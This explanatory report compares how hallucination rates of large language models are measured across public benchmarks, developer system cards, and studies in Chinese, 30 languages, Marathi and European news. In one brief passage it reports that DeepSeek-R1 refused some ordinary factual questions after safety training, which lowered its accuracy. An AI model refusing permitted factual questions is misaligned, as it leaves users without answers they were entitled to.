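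Claude cited more encyclopaedia pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which probably explains part of Claude's advantage with search. An encyclopaedia page is easier to open and to paraphrase correctly, but a specialist might prefer the research paper. Fan and colleagues could compare only Claude and GPT-5.2 with web search. Their grader could not open the links that Gemini's search returned, and the interfaces for the open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, did not offer web search.

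### The same models on different tests

The rates in the next table come from different questions, graders and denominators, so they are comparable only within a column.

| Model | AA-Omniscience: wrong, of questions without a correct answer | Vectara: hallucinated, of summaries written | HalluHard, no search: average over fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 13.6% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 | 81% (high effort) | about 15% | 64.8% (thinking) |
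| Grok 4 | 64% | above 10% | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% (high effort) | about 12% | not tested |

Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, Google's hallucination rate fell by 84 points on AA-Omniscience and by less than two points on Vectara's articles. Argon had learned to decline closed-book questions it could not answer, but a model has little reason to decline when summarizing a document it has been given. Its typical error there is to add or distort a detail. Argon's "hallucination rate" could therefore mean 4% or 12%, depending on the task.

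The FACTS leaderboard can show whether this is limited to a few models, because one team scored the same 15 models on several kinds of factuality. "Grounding" covers answers based on a supplied document, "parametric" covers closed-book questions, "search" covers questions the model can answer using a search tool, and "multimodal" covers questions about images. Scores are the percentage of acceptable answers, so higher is better. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed the first version of the grounding test in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. They also required answers to follow the user's request, which keeps a model from scoring well with an evasive reply.

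| Model, December 2025 | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 25.7 | 53.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
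| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 41.5 | 45.9 |

The margins of error are about 2 points for most scores and 3.5 for the multimodal ones, so many of these differences are real. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% of the closed-book questions correctly, against 57.1% for o3, yet it beat o3 by 22 points on grounding. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation is 0.28 between grounding and parametric scores and 0.04 between grounding and search scores, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Fifteen models are too few for precise correlations, but the rankings should agree far better if a single tendency to hallucinate governed all these tasks.

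Models can rank differently on the same task depending on what is measured. On the image questions, Cheng and colleagues separately measured whether an answer covered the essential facts and whether it avoided contradicting them. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on coverage, with 68.4% against 59.9% for GPT-5, but more of GPT-5's answers were free of contradictions, 64.7% against 57.3%. A test that counted only false statements would have ranked GPT-5 higher, whereas the FACTS score puts Gemini 3 Pro slightly ahead.

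Cheng and colleagues average the four scores for their main ranking but recommend looking at each separately. The average hides differences between models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which averaged 62.1 and 61.8. GPT-5 scored almost 14 points higher when using a search tool, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 5 points higher at limiting its answers to what a document says.

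## What developers report about their own models

Artificial Analysis, Vectara and HalluHard each give models from many developers the same test. Developers also test their own models and publish the results in launch posts and system cards, the technical and safety documents that accompany a release. The error rates they report can be far lower. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong on prompts like those people give ChatGPT, but the model's average hallucination rate on HalluHard was 38.2%, even with web search. Both figures can be right, because HalluHard uses much harder questions and checks each claim against its cited source.

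### How OpenAI grades ChatGPT answers

For its GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI had each model answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search switched on. A grading model with web access then extracted the factual claims from each answer and checked them for major and minor errors. OpenAI calculated the share of claims that contained an error of either kind and the share of responses that contained at least one major error.

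| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main, without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then reviewed the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

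This check is hard to apply to the published rates because the claims in it must have contained many more apparent errors than gpt-5-thinking's answers did. The grader and a human assessor can disagree about a claim only if one of them marks it as false. If each had marked no more than 5% of claims as false, roughly the rate for gpt-5-thinking, they could have disagreed on at most 10% of claims, but they disagreed on 25%. The claims in the check may have come from weaker models or harder prompts.

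The 75% figure also does not measure how often the grader marks true claims as false. These errors would distort the lowest rates most, as with Vectara's classifier.

### The GPT-5.2 figures

OpenAI published a similar comparison with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, based on thousands of prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations. The news site Aigazine reported the results.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
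|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine put GPT-5.2's improvement at roughly 30 to 40%, but the size depends on which earlier model it is compared with and which errors are counted. GPT-5.2 made 47% fewer incorrect claims than GPT-5.1 and 27% fewer than GPT-5. It gave 34% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-5.1 and 21% fewer than GPT-5. The improvement looks larger against GPT-5.1 because that model had done worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

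The rate per response is more useful to someone reading a single answer. About one GPT-5.2 answer in 17 contained a major error, seven times the rate per claim. Each of those answers contained at least one incorrect claim, so GPT-5.2's answers overall must have averaged about seven claims or more.

Between the August and December 2025 system cards, the error rate for GPT-5 with thinking fell from 4.5% to 1.1% per claim but rose from 4.8% to 7.3% per response. A change in how the grader extracts claims may be part of the explanation, because splitting answers into more and smaller claims would lower only the rate per claim, while easier prompts would normally lower both rates. OpenAI also sometimes retests a later version of an older model. For both reasons, its figures are best compared within one document.

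### Why these rates are so low

OpenAI's models do much worse on difficult closed-book questions, including in OpenAI's own tests. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gave hallucination rates of 49% and 52% on SimpleQA for two versions of GPT-5, with accuracies of 46% and 44%. OpenAI calculates hallucination rates and accuracies as shares of all questions, so the two versions declined to answer only about 5% and 4% of them. Artificial Analysis's formula, which leaves out the questions answered correctly, would give hallucination rates of 91% and 93% for the same results.

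Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions. Many ChatGPT prompts probably concern subjects that appear often in the training data, or ask for help with text the user has supplied. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience consist of questions selected partly because models got them wrong.

Counting claims instead of questions lowers the rate further. Suppose a user asks about something obscure, and the model replies with nine familiar background facts and one claim that answers the question. If the background facts are always right and the answer is wrong half the time, the hallucination rate is 50% per question but only 5% per claim.

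Web search accounts for much of the rest, since GPT-5 can answer nearly all SimpleQA questions correctly with it. For obscure questions asked in ChatGPT with search on, the rate should therefore fall between the traffic rate and the SimpleQA rate.

### Testing on conversations that went wrong

In 2026 OpenAI moved towards harder prompts. The hallucination section of OpenAI's July system card for GPT-5.6 covers only conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated versions of the models, used three sets:

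- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts
- conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

A grading model with web access again calculated error rates per claim and per response. The per-response rate now counts responses with any factual error, not only a major one, so it should be higher than the older measure for the same answers.

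Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two updated models, had error rates roughly 60% lower on all three sets of prompts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate was more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial set, but only about 30% lower on the other two sets. A 60% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 8% or from 2% to 0.8%, which would matter very differently to a patient or a lawyer. OpenAI plots the underlying rates in a chart but warns that they do not represent normal use.

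Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. If the prompts and grader stayed the same, and GPT-5.6 Sol's later reductions also applied to claims, GPT-5.6 Sol would make about 81% fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant on the high-stakes prompts and 75% fewer on the flagged conversations. OpenAI cautions against comparing safety scores across system cards because its datasets and graders change.

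For GPT-6, OpenAI returned to testing only on conversations in which users had flagged an error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI used the same test in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October update to those two models, and in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

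Flagged conversations are a good way to check whether OpenAI has fixed known failures, but they can exaggerate progress. For example, two models could each always fail on 10% of prompts, with the two sets of failures independent of each other. On a test made up of the first model's failures, the first would have an error rate of 100% and the second 10%, even though they are equally reliable overall. How much this affects the GPT-6 results depends on how many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI says only that they came from "prior models".

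The test also depends on what users notice. They are less likely to flag a plausible invented date than an obvious error, although the invented date may do more harm.

### A 4.2% hallucination rate with no definition

The most prominent recent figures come from OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". They are also the hardest to interpret, because the post does not define the benchmark and gives no results on it for Anthropic's or Google's models.

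The figure may not measure factual errors about the world. OpenAI lists it in the alignment section of the results, next to tests of whether a model obeys restrictions. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI describes a test of "capability hallucination", on which Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make false claims about its own abilities. This may be the same test, since the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9. If so, a model could score 0% and still get historical dates wrong.

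The numbers also changed after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the post and found that the first version, on 3 September, gave 4.2% and 12.2%. A copy saved about three hours later gave 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day the original figures had returned. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. The drop from 4.2% to 2% is more than half the original rate.

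Sampling error might explain a change of that size, but only if the test is small. For a rate of 4.2%, the margin of error is about 1.8 points with 500 items and nearly 4 points with 100. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that the system card "doesn't even include the number of test items".

The following table compares OpenAI's hallucination tests.

| Test | Total below the line | Web search for the tested model | Grader |
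|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-style prompts, August 2025 | Claims; responses | On | Model with web access |
| SimpleQA, October 2025 | All questions | Off | Not stated |
| Three hard prompt sets, August 2026 | Claims; responses | Not stated | Model with web access |
| Flagged conversations, September 2026 | Responses | Not stated | Not stated |
| "Internal hallucination benchmark", September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

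OpenAI also reports results at different reasoning effort levels. In August 2026 it ran its safety evaluations at the lowest setting available to users, because that setting accounts for most use. In the Astra launch post, it reports the best score at any effort level. Results at the lowest setting give a better idea of what an ordinary user will see.

### When inside and outside tests disagree

GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 on one test and worse on another. On AA-Omniscience in November 2025, GPT-5.1 was one of only three models with a net score above zero, while GPT-5 scored about −10. In OpenAI's comparison a month later, GPT-5.1 Thinking made more incorrect claims than GPT-5 Thinking, and more of its responses contained a major error.

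Some of the second difference could be chance, but the tests also reward different behaviour. A model can gain points on AA-Omniscience by declining more often. Declining helps much less on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, where it is rarely appropriate and most errors are probably details in a long answer. GPT-5.1 could have started declining more often when it doesn't know the answer, while also getting slightly more details wrong. Both results would then be correct, and a reader who saw only one of them would get the direction of change wrong for the other kind of use.

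OpenAI's tests showed a newer model, GPT-5.1, doing worse than an older one, which also counts in the tests' favour. But the comparison appeared alongside GPT-5.2, when a weak GPT-5.1 result no longer reflected badly on the company's latest model.

### What other developers disclose

For closed-book questions, Anthropic reports the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers. From these, readers can calculate any of the usual hallucination rates and tell whether a model improved by knowing more or by declining more. OpenAI's SimpleQA results contain the same information, since the declined share is the remainder after the correct and wrong answers.

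*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic also tests factual hallucinations and "input hallucinations" separately. Judging by the name, input hallucinations are false statements about what the user has supplied. The card also covers whether the model resists false premises and pressure from the user. These checks can catch failures that closed-book tests such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience miss, because a model that answers correctly but drops the answer when the user objects would still pass those tests.

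Other developers have tended to publish less detail. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) gives accuracy on SimpleQA Verified (a corrected selection of SimpleQA questions) and an overall score on Google's own FACTS tests. Also in 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France reported SimpleQA accuracy for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.5 and Mistral Small 3.1, respectively.

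Accuracy alone does not show whether a model answered wrongly or declined to answer the questions it did not get right. In DeepSeek's paper on R1, for example, R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese version of SimpleQA, below the 68.0% of DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. DeepSeek attributed the drop mainly to R1 refusing some questions after safety training. Without that explanation, readers would probably have concluded that R1 knew less.

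Moonshot, another Chinese developer, disclosed more. Its technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) includes Google's test of faithfulness to documents and two tests associated with Vectara, HHEM and FaithJudge. Meta's model card for Llama 4 (2025) lists no hallucination test. In these documents, disclosure varied at least as much between developers in one country as between countries. The documents are more than a year old, and practice may have changed with newer models.

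### Real conversations or equal conditions

The best argument for internal tests is that only the developer has its users' conversations. Users ask follow-up questions, attach documents and make vague requests, and no outside benchmark reproduces that mixture. The prompts are also private, so other developers cannot train on them.

OpenAI itself could have trained GPT-6 Astra on the flagged conversations, which are an obvious source of training data for reducing hallucinations. In the Astra system card, OpenAI says it built several of its alignment tests after training had ended, but it gives no such assurance about these conversations. If it trained on them or on very similar prompts, Astra's improvement would partly reflect memory of those cases.

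Internal tests may not measure the product people use either. OpenAI notes that it runs its evaluations in a research environment or through its developer interface, where outputs can differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. The model version may also differ. "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the Astra launch post is the version available to developers and in OpenAI's coding and work products, while ordinary ChatGPT chat uses another. Outside testers have the same problem, since they usually reach a model through the developer interface.

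Outside tests compare models under equal conditions. Artificial Analysis gives every developer's model the same questions and instructions, whereas OpenAI's launch post compares Astra's hallucination rate only with its predecessor's. OpenAI could have tested other developers' models too, as it did with Anthropic's on a health benchmark in the same post. Running a rival's model on users' conversations would raise privacy questions, even after OpenAI had removed identifying details, but a separate set of invented prompts would avoid them.

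Developers also have a stake in how their models score. Reuel and Hardy told Forlini that a company can quickly rerun an evaluation under different conditions and that doing so helps its marketing. Some of the changes Forlini found in the Astra launch made Astra look better against its rivals, while others raised the scores of Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, told her that late changes are normal because the model and test settings are still shifting in the days before a launch.

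Some outside testers have a stake in the results. Vectara, for example, sells a product and grades its leaderboard with its own classifier. Researchers could test the classifier's older, open version, but nobody can test OpenAI's grader without the conversations and the claims it extracted.

Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reports that OpenAI launched a Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025, a website for updating evaluation results between launches. The hub covers only a subset of OpenAI's tests, which the company chooses. OpenAI also keeps a dated change log in the Astra system card, where it recorded its correction of a faulty setting in its health evaluations. The launch post had no such log for its hallucination rates, so Forlini had to reconstruct the changes from archived copies. Chen would like companies to explain what changed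 in the assessment whenever they revise a score. For a hallucination rate, that explanation would need to include the number of test items, the denominator, the effort level and whether the model could search the web.

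## Results by language and country

Nearly all the results so far come from questions in English. On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rates of Chinese and American models overlapped almost completely, but a model may behave differently when a question is in Chinese or concerns a town in China. "Region" can mean four things here:

- where the developer is based
- the language of the question
- the country that the facts concern
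- where the user is.

In ordinary use, the user's country, the language of the question, its topic and the model tend to change together. Someone in Chengdu who asks DeepSeek in Chinese about a local bus route differs in all four from someone in Chicago who asks ChatGPT in English about a film. If the user in Chengdu gets more false answers, any of the four could be the reason.

### One difference at a time

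A tester has to change one factor and hold the others constant to isolate its effect. The table shows how this would work with American and Chinese developers. A global fact appears in sources in many languages, such as the year of the first Moon landing, while a local fact appears mainly in sources from one place.

| Effect | Developer's country | Question language | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's country | US vs China | English | Global |
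| Language | US | English vs Chinese | Global |
| Local facts | US | Chinese | Global vs local to China |
| Home advantage | US vs China | Chinese | Global vs local to China |

Measuring a home advantage requires scores for both groups of models on both global and local questions. If American models get 70% of the global questions right and Chinese models 60%, but the figures are 40% and 50% on local questions about China, the Chinese models are 10 points behind on the first set and 10 points ahead on the second, a home advantage of 20 points. A tester who asked only the local questions would see a 10-point lead and might conclude that Chinese models know more in general.

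Local questions should cover facts that are about as rare in the training text as those in the global questions. Otherwise, the comparison will measure the effect of how obscure the facts are instead of whether they are local.

To measure the effect of the user's location, a tester would ask the same assistant the same question in the same language from two countries. Location cannot affect a model that receives only the text of the question, but it can affect a consumer assistant that searches the web.

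### Thirty-seven models tested in Chinese

*Beware AI's Tall Tales* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Hong Kong's business school, compared 14 American and 23 Chinese models on questions in Chinese. The full report in Chinese, *警惕 AI“信口开河”* (蒋, 鲁 and colleagues), gives examples of each task.

| Task | Example | A model's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Add three references to a paragraph about consumers' privacy preferences | Cited three papers that do not exist |
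| Spotting a false fact | Recommend a replacement for an iPhone used in 2000 | Suggested an "iPhone 2" from 2001 |
| Spotting a contradiction | Give the line before the opening line of a famous Tang poem | Gave a later line |
| Following instructions | Write a short text that uses the character for "tree" exactly three times | Used it too often |
| Staying within a text | Check a statement against an article on Chinese gold and silverware | Accepted a comparison the article does not make |

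The top three tasks in the table produce a factual score and the other two a faithful score. Questions with a single right answer are marked all or nothing, while those that require several documents, such as the one about references, give partial credit for each correct item. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better, unlike with hallucination rates. The final score is the average of the two.

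| Model | Country | Factual | Faithful | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | United States | 72 | 100 | 86 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | United States | 73 | 92 | 83 |
| Grok 4 | United States | 71 | 80 | 76 |
| o3 | United States | 49 | 100 | 75 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (ByteDance) | China | 57 | 88 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 57 | 84 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 53 | 80 | 67 |
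| Qwen 3, thinking (Alibaba) | China | 55 | 76 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 49 | 80 | 65 |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | China | 47 | 80 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 52 | 68 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 33 | 56 | 45 |
| Spark 4.0 Ultra (iFlytek) | China | 19 | 64 | 41 |

American models did better even though the questions were in Chinese. Across all 37 models, the American ones averaged a final score of 70 and the Chinese ones 57, with a gap of about 13 points on both factual and faithful scores. The averages partly reflect which models were tested, because the American ones came from five leading companies and the Chinese ones from 14 companies of very different sizes. But the best American model also beat the best Chinese one by 13 points. The two groups still overlapped, since Doubao 1.5 Pro scored above Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta's Llama 3.3 came second to last.

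The faithful scores are less precise than they look. Jiang and colleagues do not give the number of questions, but all 37 scores are multiples of 4, as they would be with 25 questions worth 4 points each. With that many questions, a score of 80 would have a margin of error of about 16 points, and Doubao's lead over GPT-4o on this half of the test would be two questions.

The faithful score also covers more than hallucination. A model can lose points for using the character for "tree" five times when the instruction asked for three, even if the text states nothing false. The factual score is closer to what other benchmarks measure as hallucination, and the best model scored only 73 on it.

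HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, the English announcement of the results, concludes that reasoning models are better at avoiding hallucinations. The scores give only mixed support for this. Five models were ranked both with and without reasoning. The reasoning version scored higher for Claude 4 Opus (by 3 points) and Qwen 3 (by 2), but lower for Doubao 1.5 Pro (by 1), Grok 3 (by 7) and SenseTime's SenseChat V6 (by 8). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 5 points below DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on.

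These results compare developers in one language, so they cannot show whether the same models would have done better in English. They also cannot show whether models do better on subjects from their developers' own countries, because the published scores combine global subjects, such as Einstein and the iPhone, with Chinese ones, such as the Tang poem. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released several newer generations.

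Chinese SimpleQA, from 2024, is an earlier and narrower benchmark that measures factual recall without also testing format rules. Its questions are short, factual and in Chinese, each with one answer, and a grader marks every reply as correct, wrong or not attempted, as on the English SimpleQA. DeepSeek-V3 had an accuracy of 68.0% on it in early 2025. Comparing that figure with a score on the English SimpleQA would not isolate the effect of language, because the two tests ask different questions.

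### Hallucination rates in 30 languages

To compare languages, Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, trained a hallucination detector for 30 languages and used it to grade 11 small open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Ul Islam and colleagues began with about 30,000 English training examples in which a language model had inserted and labelled errors, and machine-translated them into the other languages. They then trained a version of Llama-3-8B to read a Wikipedia article and an answer and mark each token of the answer as hallucinated or not. A single detector trained on all 30 languages worked better than a separate one for each language.

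To find out how often the detector was wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 write answers with deliberate errors in every language. For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, people also marked the errors. The detector did much better against GPT-4's labels than the human ones. In German, for example, its F1 score, which combines the two measures defined below, was 89.5 against GPT-4's labels and 65.0 against the human ones.

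For the main test, GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions that Wikipedia articles in the same language could answer. The detector checked the models' answers against those articles, and ul Islam and colleagues corrected its counts with this formula:

estimated hallucination rate = (P × H) / (R × N)

H is the number of tokens the detector flagged and N is the total number of tokens. P, the precision, is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated. R, the recall, is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. If the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens with a precision of 80% and a recall of 90%, about 800 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. Dividing by 0.9 accounts for the hallucinated tokens it missed and gives an estimate of 889 tokens, or 8.9% of the total.

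Only the ratio of P to R matters, so the estimate can still be reasonable if testing the detector on GPT-4's errors makes P and R too high by a similar factor. Ul Islam and colleagues checked this with three models in the five languages that had human labels. Estimates based on the two kinds of label had a correlation of 0.83.

This check cannot detect one weakness of the correction, which is that a detector's precision falls as hallucinations become rarer. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinated tokens and 5% of the others. If 30% of the tokens in its test set are hallucinated, its precision there is 87%. If only 5% of the tokens in ordinary answers are hallucinated, it will flag 8.75% of all tokens, and the formula will give a rate of 9.5%, almost twice the true one. Answers with deliberate errors probably contain more hallucinations than ordinary answers, so the published rates may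 be too high. False alarms would also add a similar amount to the rate in every language, making real differences between languages look smaller.

Averaged over the 30 languages, the models' estimated hallucination rates ranged from 7% to 12% of tokens. Rates did not correlate with a language's share of web text or with the size of its Wikipedia. Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, 5.83%, and Hebrew had the highest, 16.81%.

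Models wrote longer answers in languages with more training text. These answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total, but the share of tokens that were hallucinated was no larger. The correlation between answer length and hallucination rate was −0.05. A user who reads a whole answer is therefore likely to encounter more errors in these languages.

Models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters had significantly higher hallucination rates overall than those with 7 to 9 billion, but this did not hold for every family. The larger of Google's two Gemma models did worse than the smaller one, and the two EuroLLM models, from a European project, did not differ significantly.

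Models that officially support more languages also had higher hallucination rates, with a correlation of 0.88 and a p-value of 0.049. These figures imply only about five data points, so a single model family could create or remove the pattern. The models ranged from Gemma, which officially supports only English, to EuroLLM, which supports 35 languages, but they also differ in developer and training data. The gap between small and large models was wider among models that support more languages, which is consistent with small models having too little capacity for many languages but does not prove it.

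The questions came from each language's own Wikipedia, so the subjects differed between languages, and the Sindhi result does not show that models know more in Sindhi than in Hebrew. Ul Islam and colleagues used only longer articles that several people had edited, and in a small Wikipedia those may cover unusually well-known subjects. They also measured whether an answer's statements were correct but not whether the answer was complete, so a short, vague answer could get a low hallucination rate.

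An earlier study, *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024), did find that hallucination rates varied by language, especially between languages with much and little training text. It had models from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families write biographies in 19 languages and compared the biographies with Wikipedia. Ul Islam and colleagues tested models from the same three families, so the disagreement is more likely due to the choice of task than the choice of models. A biography depends on dates, places and names, which a model can't work out from a pattern if it doesn't know them. Part of the difference could also come from Wikipedia, because a true statement looks unsupported if the article in a smaller language leaves it out.

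*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) provides artificial training errors in 215 languages and detectors for 30 European ones. It compares five models in English, German, Danish and Icelandic, which range from very common to very rare in training text.

### Confidence after translation and on local facts

A model could make more errors in another language and still be well calibrated if its confidence fell along with its accuracy. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Marathi, a language spoken mainly in the Indian state of Maharashtra.

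Before each model answered a question, Kale asked it how likely it was to answer correctly, and afterwards how likely its answer was to be right. The English questions were 750 from the trivia set TriviaQA, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. Google's translation service turned all of them into Marathi, and two native speakers checked samples. Three native speakers also wrote 201 new questions from Marathi news reports, such as which city a regional party leader was touring in 2023 and in which part of Nashik a tribunal halted tree-felling.

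The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence on factual questions. The figures for translated trivia are the English results plus the changes Kale reports.

| Questions | GPT-5.4, before answering | GPT-5.4, after answering | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia in English | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
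| The same trivia in Marathi | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Local facts in Marathi | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

Translation barely affected GPT-5.4. Claude's error on trivia rose by about 0.05, probably more than chance would explain, but stayed well below GPT-5.4's. On mathematics and logic, translation changed neither model's ECE by more than 0.04. Local questions had a much larger effect, raising ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 compared with the translated trivia, depending on the model and on whether it gave its confidence before or after answering.

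The models also seemed worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on local questions. Claude's pre-answer AUROC fell from 0.656 on English trivia questions to 0.558 on local ones, and GPT-5.4's fell from 0.567 to 0.521, close to random. The evidence for GPT-5.4's decline is weak because the margin of error was already about 0.05 on the 750 English questions and should be roughly twice that on the 201 local ones.

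Kale warns that locality alone may not explain the higher calibration error. The local questions ask about minor news events, which would be obscure in any language. The TriviaQA questions have been public since 2017, so models may have seen them in training. The grading also differed, with an automatic procedure marking the trivia answers and native speakers scoring the local ones between 0 and 1. Asking the local questions in English would show how much of the error comes from the language. Asking about equally minor news events in an American county would show how much comes from obscurity.

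High calibration error also occurs on questions that don't involve local facts. When GPT-5.4 gave its confidence after answering, its ECE was 0.287 on the Marathi news questions and 0.286 on logic puzzles in English. A Marathi speaker can tell little from a model's confidence on a general quiz about how far to trust it on local news.

### News questions in 18 countries

Many local questions are about news, and assistants usually answer these with the help of web search. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). For this study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the search assistant Perplexity. The questions were drawn from audiences' searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?",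 and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible.

The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 of their journalists judged them without knowing which assistant had written each one. The table gives shares of the 2,709 answers they evaluated. An issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
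|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

These rates include more than hallucinations in the usual sense. Journalists also marked answers for missing context and for presenting opinions as facts. A sourcing issue could be either a claim that the cited page did not support or an answer with no links.

The assistants were almost equal on accuracy, the category closest to factual hallucination, with significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers. Gemini's 76% therefore reflects poor sourcing far more than a higher rate of false statements. However, Gemini did worse on quotations. Of its answers with a direct quote, 20% had a significant problem with one, compared with 4% for Copilot.

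Many of the errors were outdated rather than invented. Weeks after Pope Leo XIV was elected, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster an answer that named Francis as pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also included the date of Francis's death. A later training cutoff would have fixed ChatGPT's answer, but Copilot's was wrong even though it had the relevant fact.

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Each broadcaster evaluated about 120 answers, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the range. However, the EBU warns against treating these differences as a comparison of languages or countries. Each broadcaster used its own journalists as judges and pointed the assistants to its own website, and some journalists may have been stricter and some websites easier to search.

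The data could help separate these causes. ARD and ZDF, both German broadcasters, asked the questions in German, so a large difference between their results could not come from the language or the country. Four broadcasters, from Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, asked in English. If their results varied about as much as the whole group's, language would probably matter little.

Significant issues occurred in every language and with every assistant, and an EBU press release describes the problem as "not tied to language, market or AI assistant". However, the results do not show that the issues were equally common everywhere. Assistants were less likely to leave out source links altogether when they answered in English, a difference that can be measured without judgement.

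The report also contains weak evidence that answers depend on where the user is. When Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT in French whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT replied that he was, mainly against Canada and Mexico. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity in Dutch, Perplexity replied that he was, mainly against the European Union. Both answers could mislead by leaving out the other targets. But the two cases differ in assistant, language and requested source as well as country, so they cannot show that location caused the difference. A cleaner test would have users in Montreal and Paris ask ChatGPT the same question in French, without naming a broadcaster.

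Only the BBC had also taken part in an earlier round, with answers collected in December 2024. In that round, 51% of the BBC's sample of answers had a significant issue, compared with 37% in the second round. This fall may partly reflect the second round's stories, which probably included fewer fast-moving ones, on which assistants make more errors. But the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants in the first round, which may have made those answers better and the fall smaller.

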